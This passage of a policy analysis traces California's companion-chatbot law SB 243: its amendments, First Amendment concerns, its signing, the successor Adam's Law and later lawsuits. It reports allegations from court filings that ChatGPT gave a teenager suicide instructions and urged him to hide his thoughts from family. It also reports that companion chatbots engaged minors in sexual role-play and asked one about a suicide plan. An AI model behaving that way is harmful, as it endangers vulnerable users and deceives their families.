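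If other courts took the same view, they could treat the reward ban as a rule about product design, and EFF's strict-scrutiny argument would fail at the first step. The reports, notices and warning would still raise the question of compelled speech, because the company itself is speaking in them. But the ruling was preliminary, and a Florida trial judge cannot bind California courts. Assembly Judiciary staff did not mention the ruling in their July discussion of the First Amendment. The lawsuit did not resolve the question, because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle.

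California had good reason to expect a challenge to SB 243. Staff noted that courts had blocked two of the state's earlier laws, one on addictive feeds and one on the design of services for children, while litigation continued. TechNet and other industry groups had often won such cases, according to the Daily Journal. But in September 2025, the Ninth Circuit rejected most of the industry's challenge to the feeds law in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

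Padilla told the Assembly privacy committee on 8 July that he was already working with Judiciary staff to help the bill withstand strict scrutiny. On 15 July he told the Judiciary Committee that he had tried to write the language "very narrowly" and was willing to keep working on it. Staff recorded that he was particularly interested in narrowing the reporting duty. He had not yet changed the text by 20 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff repeated that the reports and required disclosures raised First Amendment concerns.

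## What was amended, and what became law

Padilla amended SB 243 four times between March and July 2025, mostly expanding it. On 4 September, six days before the floor vote, the Assembly adopted a fifth set of amendments that cut the bill back sharply.

The January bill dealt mainly with minors. By July it covered users of every age and had gained the suicide protocol, the right to sue and independent audits with public summaries. The dated texts on CalMatters show that the first version required companies to warn both minors and their parents that chatbots might be unsuitable. On 28 March Padilla changed this to a warning for all users and removed every mention of parents from the bill.

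### Adam Raine and the letter of 27 August

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, took his own life in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Padilla described the case in a letter to fellow legislators on 27 August (California State Senate, 2025). Citing court filings, he wrote that Adam had repeatedly told ChatGPT he was going to kill himself, and that the chatbot had given him instructions and encouraged him to hide his thoughts from his family.

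The case was directly relevant to the dispute over which chatbots the bill should cover. In July, TechNet's witness had asked whether a homework helper would count as a companion chatbot, and according to the letter, Adam first used ChatGPT for homework. Padilla argued that SB 243 had to keep applying to general-purpose models because people regularly use them as companions. The lawsuit was much stronger support for his position than the newspaper profile that committee staff had relied on, though a single case cannot show how common such use is.

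Padilla also quoted OpenAI's admission that its safeguards, such as referrals to crisis lines, work best in short exchanges and can become "less reliable in long interactions". Committee staff had cited OpenAI's existing system as a sign that suicide protocols were feasible. This suggested that a company could have a protocol and still fail the users who talked to its chatbot most.

### The text of 4 September

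Padilla's letter listed the prevention of "addictive engagement patterns" first among the bill's safeguards. Eight days later that duty was gone.

| Subject | Text of 3 July | Text of 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards and encouraging more use | Reasonable steps to prevent both | No duty |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Every user, at the start and every three hours | Only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human |
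| Users the operator knows are minors | No separate duties | Disclosure that they are talking to AI, a break reminder every three hours, and reasonable measures against some sexual content |
| Suicide protocol | Must address suicidal thoughts that users express | Must aim to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and refer users who express such thoughts |
| Annual reports | How often the operator detected suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot raised it | Number of crisis referrals and a description of protocols, starting 1 July 2027 |
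| Audits | Regular and independent, with a public summary | No duty |
| Exempt products | Customer service bots | Also business tools, some video game bots and some smart speakers |
| Warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Every user | Unchanged |
| Right to sue | Anyone who suffers injury in fact | Unchanged |

Senate staff wrote that the amendments "significantly narrow the requirements" but did not say who had asked for them. Still, most of the changes correspond to objections raised at the hearings.

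The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had said that the rule on rewards and engagement would face strict scrutiny. Deleting the whole rule avoided that problem but went further than EFF's argument required, since a ban on only unpredictable rewards might have survived a court challenge.

Dropping the audits addressed the trade associations' complaint about cost. Limiting the general notice addressed their argument that people rarely mistake ChatGPT for a human, and eased the Assembly Judiciary staff's doubt about repeating the notice every three hours.

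The staff had worried most about the reports, which they thought a court might treat as compelled speech. The new text requires a company to count its own referrals, which is easier to defend than requiring it to classify what users and chatbots say. But the reports no longer include the number of times a chatbot itself brought up suicide, which would have revealed more. The amendments also required operators to measure suicidal ideation using "evidence-based methods", but did not specify which methods qualify.

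Industry got only part of what it wanted on scope. The law still defines a companion chatbot by what it is "capable of", and the business exemption covers a bot used only for purposes such as productivity, internal research or technical assistance. ChatGPT has many other uses, so it can still fall under the law.

The amendments did not address three objections. The trade associations had wanted the Attorney General to enforce the law instead of private plaintiffs. EFF had called the warning about minors overbroad and the suicide protocol vague. The protocol kept the open-ended phrase "including, but not limited to" that EFF had criticised, and was broadened to cover what the chatbot produces as well as what the user says.

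### Supporters leave, opponents stay

Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support for the bill after the amendments. In a letter that Assembly staff quoted, it said the bill would now give parents and users "a false sense of protection" and had become "little more than value signaling". It objected to the weaker notices and sexual-content rules, the new exemptions, the removal of the audits and the delay in reporting until 2027. It also predicted that companies would easily ignore a duty that depended on knowing a user's age.

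The objection to the bill's exemptions was the weakest, because the exemptions are narrow. A video game bot is exempt only if it sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A smart speaker is exempt only if it does not sustain a relationship with the user or produce replies likely to provoke an emotional response. The criticism of the knowledge requirement was better founded, because a company that never asks users their age may avoid the duties altogether.

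The Senate's final list of supporters, checked on 10 September, had three names: the California Initiative on Technology and Democracy, the California State Association of Psychiatrists and the National AI Youth Council. Common Sense Media and the American Academy of Pediatrics, California, were missing. That alone does not prove they had withdrawn, because the Transparency Coalition was missing too, and its founders thanked Padilla in the California State Senate's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards* for the bill's passage.

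All five registered opponents remained listed as opposed. TechNet's coalition appreciated "the attempt to narrow the scope" but still considered the definition too broad. EFF's position on the final text is harder to judge, because the argument Senate staff printed still addressed the reward rule the Assembly had deleted a week earlier.

### The signing and the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025 as Chapter 677 of that year's statutes, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. "Finally, there is a law that requires companies to protect their users," Garcia said in the California State Senate's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. She also said that companion chatbots would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide or help someone plan it. The law requires a protocol for preventing such content but does not guarantee that the protocol will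 work. A court would have to decide whether a company whose protocol fails has broken the law.

Padilla's office called the law the first of its kind in the nation. New York had already enacted a companion chatbot law that year, according to *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank. California's was the first with specific protections for minors. New York's law requires notices for all users at the start of a conversation and every three hours, a stricter approach that California abandoned.

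Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or other dangerous behaviour. Newsom wrote that its broad restrictions could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on these products for minors. His concern was reasonable given the wording, because a developer can reduce the risk of a harmful reply but can hardly show that a language model is incapable of one. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that he also signalled interest in building on SB 243 later.

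### The law applied to Sewell Setzer's case

Sewell lived in Florida and died almost two years before SB 243 took effect. But suppose a 14-year-old in California had the same conversations under the law as signed.

The suicide protocol would apply to Garcia's son regardless of what the company knew about his age. Her central complaint was that the chatbot never referred him to help after he disclosed suicidal thoughts, and a referral is the only thing the protocol must contain. The duty to prevent suicide and self-harm content could also cover the chatbot's question, by her account, about whether he had a plan. The law would not require anyone to alert his parents.

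Character.AI would also have had to warn him that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. That warning would at least have contradicted the app stores' rating of the product as safe from age 12. He might never have seen a general notice that the chatbot was not human, since the company could have argued that no reasonable person would mistake a television character for someone real.

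The remaining protections apply only if the company knows the user is a minor. It must then tell the user they are talking to AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. Staff put average use of Character.AI at about two hours a day, so an average user would not reach the first reminder.

The law's protection against sexual content covers only "visual material" and statements directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Garcia's lawsuit alleged highly sexualised conversations. Written role-play is not visual, and much of it might not include a direct instruction, so the company could know a boy's age and still allow some of what she described. The law also contains no duty that addresses her allegation of addictive design, because the closest rule, the one on rewards, was removed.

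A family could sue under SB 243 if it could link its loss to a violation, such as a missing referral. Proving that link would be as hard as in Garcia's case, but the law leaves other legal claims intact, so parents could still sue for wrongful death as she did.

### Whether reminders help

The notices are based on the assumption that telling people they are talking to a machine protects them. The staff analyses for the final floor votes cited no study testing this. A reminder could help someone like the Belgian man whose widow said he came to believe his chatbot was a real person. It is less useful to a user who knows the chatbot is artificial and is attached to it anyway, which Assembly staff had described as the main danger.

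A reminder might also do harm. In a Stanford study that the Future of Privacy Forum cites, 3% of the young adults who used a companion chatbot said it had temporarily stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study relied on self-reports, and the figure does not measure the effect of reminders. But for someone who feels that a chatbot is keeping them alive, an abrupt reminder that it isn't human could plausibly make things worse. That is a reason to test the wording and timing of reminders before the state relies on them.

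Detecting suicidal thoughts also creates a privacy risk. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that operators may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health. Operators must leave personal information out of their reports to the state, but that rule does not limit what they keep in their own records.

### The first year

Little is known about how well companies have complied, partly because the first reports are not due until after 1 July 2027. In a letter quoted in CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026), TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that SB 243 "has not yet been fully implemented, interpreted, or enforced". They had an interest in saying so because they were arguing against changing the law.

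Character.AI went further than SB 243 required. By March 2026 it was banning minors from its chatbots, according to Bay City News' *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Garcia's lawsuit against the company was settled before a verdict, so other companies got no judgment to learn from. The trade associations had warned that this would happen with private suits.

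In January 2026, Padilla rewrote SB 300 to close SB 243's gap on sexual content. The rewritten bill removed the word "visual" and replaced the requirement to take "reasonable measures to prevent" such material with a duty to prevent it. The trade associations, which had opposed SB 243 a few months earlier, defended its "reasonableness-based standards" and argued that under SB 300 a single failure could make a careful company liable.

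The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, praised SB 300 for covering companies that should know a user is under age, but the amended text required "actual knowledge", which is no broader than SB 243's "knows" and may be narrower. The Senate passed the bill 38–0, but on 30 August 2026 it went to the Assembly's inactive file, where bills wait without a vote.

### Adam's Law

Legislators had meanwhile introduced two similar and much more ambitious bills, Padilla's SB 1119 in the Senate and Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks's AB 2023 in the Assembly. The opposition had softened somewhat. In a June letter, CalChamber (2026) and its partners opposed AB 2023 unless it was amended, but called it "an important step in the right direction". AB 2023 went to the inactive file on 30 August at Padilla's request (CalMatters, *AB 2023*, 2026). SB 1119 went forward, and Newsom signed it on 10 September as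 Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI, which Raine's parents were suing, supported the bill.

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, its suicide protocol and its right to sue, but replaces the duties towards known minors. Operators must now either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, so a company no longer gains by not knowing how old its users are. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that apps will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. For chatbots on the web, companies may need methods such as facial age estimation or identity documents. The Legislature passed these rules a year after trade associations complained, in July 2025, about the cost of age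 checks that SB 243 did not require.

The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, restores in a new form much of what SB 243 lost:

- For users under 18, the default limits are one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change them.
- Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively, expressing romantic interest in them or suggesting that they need to return often.
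- Independent audits come back, with the first due by 1 January 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

The text also brings back a role for parents. When there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. At that stage the text lets operators choose the crisis line, although Lecher wrote that they will have to alert parents.

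The enforcement rules moved partly towards what industry had asked for in 2025. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children and parents can sue only for actual harm, with no $1,000 minimum award. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its protections for children start on 1 July. The law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a later date for the deletion, so those duties appear to lapse six months before their replacements begin. The suicide protocol and the general warning continue throughout.

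Federal policy could still change how companion chatbots are regulated. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven companies' chatbots on the day SB 243 passed. The GUARD Act, introduced in Congress the following month, would go beyond either California law by banning AI companions for minors. Technology companies have also begun drafting rules themselves. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that they were trying to shape state laws to exempt some of their key products.

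### Lawsuits

A suit reported on 4 December 2026 may test how far SB 243 reaches. Nadeze Connelly, of the San Francisco Bay Area, sued Google and the developer of PolyBuzz, a role-playing app, on behalf of her nine-year-old daughter. According to Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026), she alleges that the girl had days of sexually explicit and violent role-play with a chatbot, and that the companies violated California's chatbot law. The law in question is almost certainly SB 243, since Adam's Law is not yet in force. The developer did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

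According to the complaint, the girl downloaded the app without any age check or warning. If nobody asked her age, the developer can argue that it did not know she was a minor and owed her none of the duties that depend on that knowledge. The claim over the missing warning may be stronger, because SB 243 requires a warning for every user. Connelly would still have to show that the lack of one contributed to the harm. Google's position is less clear, because a court would have to decide whether an app store counts as an operator.

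SB 243's warning may be vulnerable to a legal challenge. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has asked a federal court in California to strike down a different state law that requires mental health warnings on social media. According to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*, the group argues that the state cannot force a company to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. A ruling for NetChoice would strengthen EFF's earlier objection to SB 243's warning. However, a court could find the chatbot warning milder, since it says only that the product "may not be suitable for some minors".
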